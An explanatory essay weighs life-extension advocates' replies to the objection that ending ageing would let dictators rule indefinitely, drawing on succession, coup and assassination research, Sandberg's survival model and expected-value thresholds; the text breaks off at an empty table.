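# Life-extension advocates' replies to the "immortal dictators" objection

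## The objection and the reply that it cannot justify ageing for everyone

Radical life extension is medicine that would slow, stop or reverse ageing enough to add many decades or centuries of healthy life. No such treatment exists for people yet, though researchers have lengthened the lives of nematode worms tenfold and of mice by half, according to *The ethics case for longevity science* (Han and de Magalhães, 2026). De Magalhães, who studies ageing at the University of Birmingham, says that calorie restriction, which dates from 1935, is still the most robust method available (*João Pedro de Magalhães on the Ethics of Longevity*, Lifespan Research Institute).

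The moral argument about ending ageing is well ahead of the science. A common objection, known as the "immortal dictators" objection, is that trying to end ageing is dangerous or wrong because dictators would stop ageing too and could rule indefinitely.

Most of the replies come from a small circle of advocates. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, co-founded the SENS Research Foundation to work on repairing the damage bodies accumulate over a lifetime. In *Can We and Should We Give Ourselves Indefinite Youth?*, De Grey (2015) lists the objection among "bewildering inanities" and asks what proportion of dictators die of ageing anyway. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, built a statistical model of the question and discussed the question on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The Life Extension Advocacy Foundation answered the objection for a general audience at lifespan.io,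 which now carries the Lifespan Research Institute name.

Critics use the word "immortal", but advocates mean "ageless". An ageless person does not decline with the years but can still die by violence, accident or infection. Diana Schaub, a political scientist who sat on the US President's Council on Bioethics, made this distinction in her reply to de Grey's *Old People Are People Too*. She wrote that death would still come, though no longer as the predictable end of a life cycle. Scientific American's *Immortality* makes much the same point from the sceptics' side: if every age-related cause listed on death certificates were eliminated, people would still die from accidents, homicides and suicides.

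The subject reached the news in September 2025, when a live microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both in their seventies, talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Lakshmy Ramakrishnan, an Indian policy researcher, called the exchange "half serious, half joking" on *The Geopolitics of Living Forever*, a November 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations. Russia has a state longevity programme. UnHerd (2024) reported that the authorities were promising printed human organs within six years, and in April 2026 officials announced work on an anti-ageing treatment. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, calls Putin's programme modest and says that the most advanced anti-ageing treatments on sale anywhere almost always prove to be quackery.

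### Three premises

Spelled out, the objection needs three premises:

1. Without ageing, dictators would rule much longer.
2. Longer rule by one person means more tyranny.
3. That harm outweighs the benefit to everyone else of not ageing.

Advocates dispute all of them. This section starts with the weighing of harm against benefit, because if the benefit is larger, the objection fails even if every dictator would rule for centuries.

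Some critics openly accept ageing for everyone if it stops tyrants from living longer. Leonard Hayflick, one of the best-known scientists of ageing, says in *This Famous Aging Researcher Doesn't Want Us to Live Forever* (Nautilus) that he would rather grow old and die than let tyrants, mass murderers and people who cause wars live longer. Other writers fear larger consequences than longer lives for such people.

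In *What the Future Holds* (2005), a preview of the chapter he published as *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and Hitler's Reich lost a war in its thirteenth year. For Caplan, whether this brevity was luck or built into totalitarianism depends on the succession problem, the difficulty a dictatorship has in passing power to someone who will keep the regime as it was. As long as free countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their faith in the system. Caplan therefore warns, "Technologically, the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession." He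 sees the political danger as movement towards world government, which would leave no free countries for a regime to fall behind.

Caplan's warning applies directly to radical life extension, because a ruler who does not age needs no heir. He puts the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, an estimate Sandberg rejects. Caplan fears stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime, usually imagined as global, that lasts for many centuries or permanently. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) considers this improbable but serious enough to plan against, and identifies advanced AI as another way around the succession problem.

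Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, states the objection most directly in *Against immortality?* (2022). He imagines a button that would have freed people from ageing and disease 3,000, 1,000, 300 or 100 years ago, and he does not want to press it. Many repressive dictators die of natural causes. If none had, he thinks it much more likely that one would have conquered the world and set up a regime that kept him in control permanently. This would be an example of value lock-in, in which one set of aims controls society so firmly that later generations cannot change it.

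A commenter pointed Cotton-Barratt to Sandberg's model, which concerns the typical dictator. Cotton-Barratt found it only somewhat reassuring. He worries about the rare exceptions, perhaps 2% of dictators, who would find a way to make their control of a country unbreakable and keep it for a thousand years or more. There is too little historical data to identify such people in advance.

"For good" does overstate what medicine alone could achieve. Another commenter under the post, smallsilo, took the death rate of Americans aged 15 to 34, about 0.1% a year, and assumed it applied at every age. Half of an ageless population would then die within about 700 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.001, is 693). Dictators lead riskier lives than young Americans. But 700 years is ample time to do what Cotton-Barratt fears, and a regime could outlast its founder.

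He would raise life expectancy by 10% or 50% without much hesitation, but he balks at a hundredfold increase. He guesses that an ideal society would have immortality, but thinks ours should perhaps wait until it can handle it.

### The cure that would also save the tyrant

*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, lifespan.io's reply, is a thought experiment. It is probably by Nicola Bagalà, a mathematician and longevity advocate whose entry on the Lifeboat Foundation's *About* page lists a February 2017 post called "Tyrants would live forever" and an October 2019 video episode on the same theme.

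Suppose an evil dictator rules one country, and suppose that everyone in the world is born with a disease. It is not infectious. It takes decades to do its work, makes the later years miserable and always kills. Should the world refuse to develop a cure, so that the dictator will eventually die? Would you answer differently if you lived in that country? The author bets on "no way" both times, for these reasons:

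- Ordinary people vastly outnumber tyrants, and the disease kills them too. The dictator's own subjects suffer twice over. People in peaceful democracies die to remove someone who poses no direct threat to them.
- The tyrant's death may not end the tyranny, since a slow disease leaves plenty of time to appoint an heir.
- If the aim is to end the oppression, arresting or killing the dictator is quicker and more likely to work than waiting decades for an illness.

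The disease is ageing. Nobody proposes to withhold cancer treatment because a tyrant might need it, so the author concludes that people who would withhold a treatment for ageing apply a double standard.

This argument is very strong against Hayflick, because it is hard to see how a few dozen bad rulers, however long they lasted, could justify the death of nearly everybody else. The analogy is weaker than it looks against Cotton-Barratt. A reader who answers "no way" is likely to picture a cured dictator who then dies at 85 like anyone else. To match the real case, the story has to add that the dictator will never die of natural causes. To match Cotton-Barratt's fear, it has to add that this dictator may one day rule the whole world. The author's first reason, that tyrants are few, then loses much of its force, because even one tyrant could rule everyone.

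The author partly recognises this, granting that people treat ageing differently because it is certain to reach every tyrant and because a dictatorship might never end without it. The author replies that waiting for old age is also a gamble, since the tyrant may find an heir first. That is true, but the gamble sometimes succeeds, so it still has some value. De Magalhães explains the double standard more plainly in his interview with the Lifespan Research Institute. He says that curing cancer would add single-digit years to life expectancy, while curing ageing would change how human societies work, and he suspects that this is why people judge the two differently. His explanation makes the double standard look less like a mistake.

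De Magalhães's own paper with Han does not discuss dictators. Its closest passage concerns influential people who stay in their posts for centuries while society becomes rigid around them. Han and de Magalhães reply that term limits and elections can provide the turnover, and that relying on death for it would "instrumentalise death as a policy tool". This reply works for professors and prime ministers but not for dictators, who ignore term limits. De Magalhães conceded as much when the interviewer raised the case shortly after publication, calling immortal dictators "a valid concern" and saying he sees no easy solution.

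Han and de Magalhães's paper is more useful for its discussion of overpopulation, which relies on the person-affecting view. On this view, an act can be right or wrong only because of what it does to particular people. The hypothetical inhabitants of a future century are not particular people, so their claims should not outweigh those of someone ageing today. Applied to dictators, the principle seems to forbid letting living people die for the sake of generations who might otherwise be born under a tyrant. But if ageing ends soon, many of the people living under that tyrant in 300 years will be people who are alive now.

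### Whether a ban would reach the rulers

Withholding a cure for ageing only helps if the dictator goes without it. New therapies reach the wealthy first, as de Magalhães accepts, and rulers have long been interested in extending their own lives. China's first emperor took mercury for this purpose. Stalin's state, as Bozrova recounts, backed the pathophysiologist Alexander Bogomolets and his serum against ageing, and Bogomolets won the Stalin Prize in 1941.

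A ban on life-extension treatment in democracies would not stop Russia or China from developing it. The worst outcome might then follow, in which an ageless ruler governs subjects who still grow old. In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post, NunoSempere raised a similar concern about private control, that without altruistic investment the treatment might by default end up with "inordinately selfish billionaires".

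This argument is stronger against banning an existing treatment than against slowing the research, because a dictator cannot obtain a drug that nobody has invented. Ageing research draws on immunology, genomics and AI, as Han and de Magalhães stress, and one government would struggle to complete it alone if everybody else stopped. But those neighbouring fields would continue and keep producing results that government could use. A general slowdown would probably delay treatment for dictators too, though perhaps by less than for their subjects.

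### What a year of delay would have to buy

De Grey accepts in *Old People Are People Too* that much longer lives may have bad side-effects. He says the question is whether these would outweigh the benefit of ending the suffering caused by ageing, which kills around 90% of people in industrialised countries.

Advocates often count deaths from ageing by the day. In Nick Bostrom's *The fable of the dragon tyrant*, ageing is represented by a dragon that eats ten thousand people every evening. The usual figure for the real toll, also given in *Ethics of Life Extension*, is about 100,000 deaths a day. At that rate, a year's delay in ending ageing means about 36.5 million more deaths. This is roughly true even if the roll-out is slow, because the delay pushes all of it back by a year.

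Let N be the number of lives that a permanent tyranny would ruin, and let Δp be the amount by which one year's delay lowers the probability of such a tyranny. Delay pays only if

Δp × N > 36.5 million.

If lock-in is counted as the loss of everyone now alive, about 8 billion people, then Δp has to exceed 36.5 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points, to justify a single year of delay. Ten years of delay would have to cut the risk by 4.6 points, and 200 years by 91.

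Suppose that ageless dictators would add 5 percentage points to the chance of permanent world tyranny, and that waiting 200 years would remove all of that added risk at a steady rate. Both assumptions favour the critics. Each year of delay then reduces the risk by 0.025 percentage points, about an eighteenth of the reduction required.

The calculation also values life under the tyrant at zero, the same as death. The threshold doubles to 0.91 points if such a life is worth half a free one, and falls if it is worse than death.

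But N is the number that matters most. In a steady population of 8 billion people who each live 80 years, about 100 million people are born every year, and a lasting tyranny will harm them too.

| Who counts as lost | Lives ruined | Cut in risk that a year's delay must buy |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8 billion | 0.46 points (1 in 220) |
| Also those born over 1,000 years | 108 billion | 0.034 points (1 in 3,000) |
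| Also those born over 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 0.0036 points (1 in 28,000) |
| Also those born over a million years | 100 trillion | 0.00004 points (1 in 2.7 million) |

On the invented figure of 0.025 points a year, delay begins to pay once the tyranny would last about 1,400 years.

Advocates can partly answer this. At smallsilo's 0.1% annual risk of death, a person spared from ageing would live another thousand years on average, compared with the 80 years per life assumed in the table. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore raises the lower three thresholds roughly twelve- or thirteenfold, but they still approach zero as the tyranny gets longer.

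The answer therefore depends heavily on a dispute in population ethics. Readers who follow Han and de Magalhães in putting existing people first will focus on the top row, where delay looks indefensible. Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future, will focus on the bottom row.

Commenters on Cotton-Barratt's post disagreed in much the same way. Matt Brooks argued that waiting 200 years would condemn billions to an early death, and said he would need convincing that the reduction in lock-in risk was worth it. Ben Millwood replied that totalitarian lock-in could also put billions of lives at stake. Brooks answered that if waiting 200 years reduced the risk from 0.4% to 0.39%, figures he called "obviously made up", it would be a mistake that led to billions of deaths.

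If only the present generation counts, Brooks is right by an enormous margin. A hundredth of a percentage point of 8 billion lives is 800,000 expected lives, whereas ageing would kill 7.3 billion people over the two centuries. But on the same figures, waiting is better if the tyranny would ruin more than 73 trillion lives. At 100 million births a year, it would take about 730,000 years for that many people to be born. Cotton-Barratt answered Brooks along these lines, writing that a longtermist might hesitate to take risks that "jeopardize the entire future to save billions alive today".

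A commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast then sided with Brooks, arguing that treating immortal dictators as one scenario and the billions of lives lost to them as another counts the same harm twice. For this commenter, the real question was whether ending ageing would save or lose lives on balance. The objection to double-counting is correct as a point about accounting, and it applies to anyone who counts a tyrant's victims and then adds the horror of tyranny as a separate harm. It does not apply to Millwood, who counted the victims once, and it does not change the thresholds in the table.

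Brooks pointed out that ending ageing would also spare great minds like John von Neumann and Benjamin Franklin, as well as tyrants, and expected such people to outnumber and outmanoeuvre any would-be world dictator. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this benefit should be counted but feared that a dictator would target them first.

AllAmericanBreakfast also doubted that anyone will ever face Cotton-Barratt's button, because research is more likely to add a year of youth occasionally, and society can observe the effects of each addition before the next arrives. Han and de Magalhães also expect gradual progress, with time for institutions to adapt. This is a good reason not to hold back now over most side-effects of longer life, but it is a weaker reason in the case of lock-in, which by definition cannot be corrected afterwards.

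Δp, the amount agelessness adds to the risk, depends on how long dictators would last and what their deaths change, and ethical arguments cannot settle either question. De Grey has three replies on these points, which the political theorist Charles Rubin sets out in The New Atlantis in order to attack them: people can still kill a tyrant, the spread of democracy will stop tyrannies from arising, and a known tyrant may be better than an unknown successor.

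## Assassinations, coups and how long ageless dictators would last

De Grey answers the first premise by arguing that people could still kill an ageless tyrant. His original text is hard to trace, and most readers will know it only from Rubin's summary in The New Atlantis. De Grey told Nason (2007), in *Aubrey de Gray*, that his website had a detailed answer on "immortal tyrants". That answer may be the text Rubin attacks.

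In 2015, de Grey asked what proportion of dictators die of ageing. If the proportion is small, ending ageing would remove only a small part of the danger that dictators face, and they would last only a little longer than they do now.

### The list of fallen tyrants

*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* argues that dictatorships are usually ended by other people, citing Mussolini, Napoleon, Hitler, Charles I, Rasputin, Nicholas II, Pol Pot, Idi Amin, Mobutu, Ceausescu and Milosevic. It lists Stalin and Castro as exceptions who died of old age, but argues that if they had lived longer, they would probably not have kept escaping assassins indefinitely.

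The list contains errors. Rasputin was a mystic at the court of Nicholas II and never ruled. Castro fell ill in 2006, handed his duties to his brother and died out of power in 2016. His case still helps the critics, because failing health ended his rule in his late seventies. There are also more exceptions than the author suggests. Mao, Franco and Kim Il-sung all died in power at 82, Mao after 27 years, Franco after 36 and Kim after 46.

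Foreign armies helped bring down the dictator in six of the remaining ten cases. A coalition of European powers defeated Napoleon. The king of Italy dismissed Mussolini two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily, and Hitler shot himself when Soviet troops were in central Berlin. Vietnam drove out Pol Pot, Tanzania drove out Amin, and Rwanda and Uganda backed the rebels who took Mobutu's capital. A dictator who ruled the whole world, which is what Caplan and Cotton-Barratt fear most, would face no foreign armies.

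A list of examples cannot establish what happens to most tyrants. In *Ageless Mortals* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Schaub picks the opposite examples, writing that every era has had tyrants who "die in their beds". Both statements can be true, and we would need a full count to know which ending is more common.

### How autocrats lose power

The standard database for such counts is Archigos, which records when and how each national leader took and left office. The political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza describe it in *Introducing Archigos*.

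Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) covers 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise accounted for 62, assassins for 20 and foreign intervention for 16.

These figures suggest that de Grey emphasises the wrong danger in his reply. Assassins account for only 7% of the total, and a dictator has much more to fear from his own generals and ministers. But Svolik's 303 leaders exclude those who died of natural causes, so the figures cannot show what proportion of dictators die of ageing.

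Assassinations of leaders are rare, but killing an autocrat can make a move to democracy more likely. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, in which 59 leaders died. They compared successful attempts with failed ones because, once an assassin has fired a shot or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would mislead, since assassins may strike when a country is already in turmoil. Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than those whose autocrat survived.

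This is good evidence that killing a tyrant can work, but weaker evidence that anyone can rely on it, since about four in five attempts failed.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg tried to answer de Grey's question directly with a three-step model, which he describes in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

He began with a database of political leaders and used published indices to pick out the most authoritarian. He then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics for studying how long patients survive. Here the "patients" are rulers, and "death" is the loss of power for any reason. In its simplest form the model is

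h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βa),

where h(t) is the hazard for a ruler who has been in power for t years, h₀(t) is a baseline that depends only on those years, a is the ruler's age, and β measures how strongly age matters. Each time a ruler falls, the method compares his age with the ages of all the other rulers who had lasted at least as long. If the ones who fall tend to be older, β is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of age raises the hazard by 3%. A ruler aged 70 would then face 1.8 times the hazard of a ruler aged 50 who had been in power equally long, because 1.03 to the power of 20 is 1.8.

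Last, Sandberg removed the effect of age and calculated how long the same rulers would have lasted. He found that they would have stayed in power four years longer on average. Their actual average tenure was "something like 12 years or more".

Sandberg does not seem to have published a written version, which is unfortunate because people have widely repeated the four-year figure without its margin of error, its list of dictators or its treatment of rulers who were still in office when the data ended. For example, one reader offers it as the short answer to the whole question in the comments on Howard (2024), in *Forever Leaders*.

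If the figure is right, the answer to de Grey's question would be about a quarter, counting rulers whom age weakened as well as those it killed. This assumes, for simplicity, that the chance of a ruler's tenure ending is the same every year. An average tenure of 12 years then corresponds to a yearly chance of 1 in 12, and an average of 16 years to 1 in 16. The difference, 1/12 − 1/16 = 1/48, is a quarter of 1/12.

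A quarter is a minority, as de Grey implied, but it is not negligible. Ending ageing would lengthen the average reign by a third, but it would make a 100-year reign about nine times as likely. The chance of a dictator ruling that long would rise from (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, to (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%.

Ageing may also matter more now than it did for most of the rulers in the historical record. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so ten extra years would multiply it by about 2.4 if nothing else had changed. Medicine has improved since 1950, and Nyrup examines this as one possible reason dictators have got older. But a model fitted to several decades of data could still understate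 what today's dictators stand to gain from not ageing.

### Would Stalin still be in power?

Caplan's estimate of 80% is very hard to reconcile with Sandberg's average. 80,000 Hours reported the estimate in 2018, 65 years after Stalin died. At an annual hazard of 1 in 16, the chance of lasting another 65 years is (15/16)⁶⁵, or about 1.5%. An 80% chance would require an annual hazard of about 1 in 290.

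| Hazard per year | Average tenure | Chance of lasting 65 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 (dictators who age) | 12 years | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 16 (Sandberg's ageless dictators) | 16 years | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 years | 27% | 13% |
| 1 in 290 (Caplan's ageless Stalin) | 290 years | 80% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 94% | 90% |

Sandberg's figure is an average over all dictators, including those who fall within months. But Caplan is talking about Stalin, who had killed nearly all his serious rivals and had held power for about 29 years when he died, counting from Lenin's death in 1924.

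Sandberg's description of the data gives Caplan some support. Sandberg says the hazard is high when a dictator first takes power, because he has many enemies, and falls as he gets rid of his competitors. It then stays fairly low before slowly rising again, partly because of ageing. An ageless ruler who survived the dangerous early years would avoid the part of this rise caused by ageing, so his prospects would be better than the 1 in 16 in the table, though Sandberg does not say how much better.

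Stalin's 29 years in power are not enough to establish his hazard, because about 15% of rulers with a yearly hazard of 1 in 16 would last that long through luck alone. Under a rule of thumb due to Laplace, which starts by treating every possible hazard as equally likely, someone who has survived n years has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of surviving m more. For Stalin, the chance of surviving another 65 years would be 30/95, or about 32%. This ignores everything we know about other dictators, so I would not put much weight on it, but it shows how much the answer depends on what we assume before looking at Stalin.

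The events after Stalin's death can support either side. Within four months his colleagues had arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and before the end of the year they had him shot. This showed that Stalin's circle could act against a dangerous man, but they had worked under Stalin for decades, in greater danger, without ever moving against him.

The lifespan.io article is right that Stalin would not have escaped "indefinitely", since any constant yearly risk above zero would eventually end every ruler's time in power. But at a risk of 1 in 290 per year, half of such rulers would still be in power after 200 years.

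### Would an ageless ruler be harder to remove?

Sandberg's calculation removes the effect of age and holds everything else constant. Rubin, answering de Grey in The New Atlantis, argues that the rest would change too. Tyrants already guard themselves carefully, and they would take even more care if they stood to lose centuries of life and power. A would-be assassin would have just as much to lose. Most people under a tyranny already avoid trouble, so Rubin expects tyrannicide to become even rarer.

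The same reasoning applies to coups, which matter more. Suppose a general has L years left to live and a coup would succeed with probability p. If it succeeds, he rules for T years, and each year in power is worth g ordinary years of life to him on top of the life he would have had anyway. If it fails, he dies. The coup is worth attempting if

p × g × T > (1 − p) × L.

At even odds, g must exceed L/T. For a general with 30 years to live who expects to rule for 12, a year in power must be worth more than 2.5 ordinary years. For an ageless general with 1,000 years to live who expects to rule for 16, it must be worth more than 62. These figures illustrate Rubin's argument, which looks very strong.

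But it assumes that the general cares as much about a year 900 years from now as about next year, and few people do. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, 1,000 years of life are worth about 20 years today, and 30 years are worth about 15. The years in power are also worth less, and the threshold rises only slightly, from about 1.7 to about 1.8.

Real plotters do not seem to be put off by having a long life ahead of them. Muammar Gaddafi seized power in Libya at 27, and Samuel Doe seized it in Liberia at 28. Young men may take such risks because they are young, and nobody knows whether a man of 300 with a youthful body would behave the same way.

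Sandberg observes that the powerful people around a dictator may eventually get "fed up on waiting". An ambitious deputy who cannot hope to inherit power when the ruler dies of old age has a stronger reason to move against him. But agelessness could also help a dictator keep power. Schaub imagines a Stalin who uses it as a tool of political control. A ruler who controlled the supply of the treatment could give it to loyal generals and stop it for anyone he suspected.

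Simon Dufour, a commenter on Rubin's post, accepted that ageless rulers would be cautious but argued, more hopefully, that they would avoid risky grabs for power and pursue their aims slowly. Rubin agreed that they might be more patient, but wondered whether this would only make them "more insidious tyrants". Rubin's objection gives good reason to doubt that the hazard would stay at 1 in 16, but it does not show that it would fall.

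### The rare ruler nobody can remove

Cotton-Barratt's worry about the exceptional 2% who might rule for a thousand years would stand even if Sandberg were right about the typical dictator.

Suppose that 98% of ageless dictators have a 1 in 16 chance of losing power each year and the other 2% have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Average tenure is then 0.98 × 16 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 36 years, compared with 16 if they all faced the higher risk. The chance that a new dictator lasts a century rises from 0.16% to about 2%, and nearly all of that comes from the 2% at lower risk.

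Historical data could easily miss rulers with an unbreakable hold on power, because ageing has always removed them before they could stand out. In a hypothetical database of 500 dictators, each with the ordinary 1 in 12 chance of losing power each year, about 24 would last 35 years or more by luck. Ten rulers with an unbreakable hold would be hard to distinguish from those 24, because they would still die in their eighties, as Franco and Kim Il-sung did.

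There is better evidence for the weaker claim that hazards differ from one ruler to another. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu, 2024) also used Cox models, and found that leaders who came to power in a coup faced a significantly higher risk of removal than leaders already in office who unlawfully extended their own rule (an "autocoup"). In the discussion under Howard's post, Yoav Ravid replied to the four-year figure that dictators differ from democratic leaders more in how much their tenures vary than in how long they rule on average.

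None of this shows that anyone has ever had a hazard as low as 1 in 1,000. That is about the death rate of young Americans from all causes, so a ruler with that hazard could face almost no risk from coups, uprisings or assassins. If the exceptional hazard is 1 in 200 instead, the chance that a new dictator lasts a century is still about 1.4%, but the chance that he lasts a thousand years falls from 0.7% to about 0.01%. A century of one man's rule therefore looks much more likely than the millennium Cotton-Barratt fears, at least while the ruler depends on human guards and soldiers who can turn on him.

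Matt Brooks expected outside pressure to prevent even the rare cases, citing the world's strong reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Another commenter took the same war as evidence for the other side, because one tyrant had put the whole world in a precarious position.

A small share of exceptional rulers would also matter more over time, because ordinary dictators fall and are replaced, while the exceptional ones stay. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, puts the number of dictators in the world at 55. Suppose that number stays constant, and that 2% of all dictators, present and future, have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power each year. These exceptional rulers would hold about 7 of the 55 countries after a century, and more than half in the long run.

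## Succession, democracy and the rulers who already rule for life

An ageless dictator is worse than a series of ageing ones only if a dictator's death tends to improve matters. Advocates doubt that it does, because many dictators already rule for life and their regimes outlast them. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* points out that a tyrant can leave an heir. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had answered Hayflick similarly: "New monsters readily spring up to replace the old." The line is from his own book, which he quotes in the mailing-list thread *Disasterbation from Fukuyama* (Broderick, 2002).

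### Four successions

North Korea is the best case for this reply because its police state survived the deaths of two rulers. Kim Il-sung spent about twenty years preparing his son Kim Jong-il to succeed him. Kim Jong-il took over in 1994, presided over a famine and left the country to his own son, Kim Jong-un, in 2011.

In Cuba, Fidel Castro's brother Raúl allowed more private business and ended the exit permits that Cubans had needed to travel abroad. He gave up the presidency in 2018 and the party leadership in 2021, both to Miguel Díaz-Canel, who was born after the revolution. The Communist Party remained the only legal party throughout.

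China is harder to classify. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successor had arrested Mao's widow and her closest allies. Deng Xiaoping was in control by the end of 1978, and the communes were soon gone. Daily life changed enormously for most Chinese people, but the party that Mao led still governs half a century later, so anyone counting regimes would record no change.

Spain is the clearest counterexample, and it is also a problem for the argument about heirs, because Franco did name one. In 1969 he chose Juan Carlos, who swore loyalty to the principles of the regime. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. Basque separatists had also contributed to the change in 1973, when they killed Luis Carrero Blanco, the prime minister whom Franco trusted to keep the system going.

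### How often a regime outlives its ruler

In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They compared what followed these deaths with what followed other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits. They gave the main figures in *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

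| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Collapsed regimes that gave way to democracy | 30% | 46% |

Multiplying the chance of collapse by the chance that democracy follows gives about 4% for natural deaths (13% × 30%), or roughly three of the 79, and about 26% for other exits (57% × 46%).

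These figures strongly support the advocates' conclusion, though not their explanation of it. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, most autocrats avoid naming a successor because an heir could build a following and take over early. The regime survives because the ministers and generals around a dying ruler chose to back him and would risk their own privileges by fighting each other. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the elite gave power to the prime minister instead of the chairman of the Senate, as the constitution required, and little else changed.

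However, comparing deaths in office with other ways rulers leave power makes the advocates' case look stronger than it is. A successful revolt usually ends the regime, so few regimes survive one. To judge what agelessness would change, we need to compare regimes whose ruler died with regimes whose ruler lived on, which the published figures allow us to do roughly. About 13% of regimes fell within a year of the ruler's death. Over the next four years, the share still surviving fell from 87% to 76%, or about 3% a year. If those later years are typical, a regime is about four times as likely to fall in the year after its ruler dies as in an ordinary year.

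The risk also depends on the kind of dictatorship. Highly personalised regimes, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed after 22% of leaders' deaths, compared with 6% for regimes with stronger institutions. Agelessness would matter most in these personalised regimes. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that once a personalist leader has held office for 20 years, as Putin has, he is most likely to leave by dying. The answer to de Grey's question about what proportion of dictators die of ageing is therefore less comforting for entrenched rulers than for dictators in general. The researcher added that even personalist regimes usually survive the leader's death.

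### What changes when the regime does not

A regime can survive while life under it changes, as in China, so a count of regimes misses part of what a ruler's death does. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tried to measure some of the rest by looking at economic growth. (They are the economists who later compared successful and failed assassinations.)

Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, because the timing of these deaths is more or less random. Ordinary changes of leader would make the comparison misleading, since economic trouble often causes them. The dataset covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since a failing economy might provoke an assassin, and had enough data on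 57 of the others.

For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth goes up and down anyway. If its yearly variance in a country is σ², the difference between two five-year averages will have a variance of 2σ²/5 by chance alone. In simplified form, their test statistic is

J = the average, over all the deaths, of (change in growth)² ÷ (2σ²/5).

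J should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The result for autocrats implies that a ruler one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. Over 20 years, that would make an economy about 50% larger than it would otherwise have been.

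This is evidence against the strong form of the advocates' reply. If heirs carried on as before, growth would not shift when an autocrat died, and J would stay near 1.

But the shifts went in both directions. Growth rose by 0.4 points on average after an autocrat's death and fell by 0.5 after a democrat's, and the gap between the two was not statistically significant. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found an effect only for those who ruled without political parties, which fits the finding that personalised regimes are the most likely to collapse when the ruler dies.

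Jones and Olken's most striking examples need careful interpretation. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique it went from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4% under successors who also made peace and allowed other parties. However, Machel died in a plane crash, which would also have killed a ruler who didn't age. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, points out that Jones and Olken's method can show that leaders matter in general but reveals little about what any particular leader contributed. Economic growth also doesn't measure freedom. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars are rare enough that their data could have missed a change.

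### Each death as a fresh chance

Robert Wiblin put to Sandberg a version of the objection that doesn't assume successors are better on average. He argued in Wiblin and Harris that a leader's death reshuffles power and makes the outcome more variable, and that the result is sometimes democracy. If Kim Jong-un never aged, North Korea would lose those periods of turbulence.

More variety in outcomes helps if the good ones last longer than the bad ones. A cruel successor will eventually die too, but a country that becomes a democracy may stay one.

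In the Soviet Union, Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. The first two deaths changed little, but the third brought Mikhail Gorbachev to power, and the Soviet state was gone by the end of 1991. If survival were measured five years after Chernenko's death, in March 1990, the regime would count as having survived.

For a typical dictator, though, Wiblin's argument has little force. On Sandberg's averages, an ageless dictator would have about a 1 in 16 chance of losing power each year, and ageing adds about 1 in 48. Suppose that exits caused by ageing lead to democracy 4% of the time and all others 26% of the time. The yearly chance of democracy is then

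(1/16 × 26%) + (1/48 × 4%) = 1.6% + 0.1%.

Ageing accounts for only about a twentieth of transitions from dictatorship to democracy. Dictators fall fairly often for other reasons, and those falls are much more likely to bring democracy.

The result is very different for the rare ruler whom nobody can remove, because only death would reopen the question of who governs. One example is a hypothetical dictatorship in which every ruler dies of natural causes after 25 years and the averages from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz apply to each death.

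| Period | Natural deaths | At least one collapse | At least one move to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
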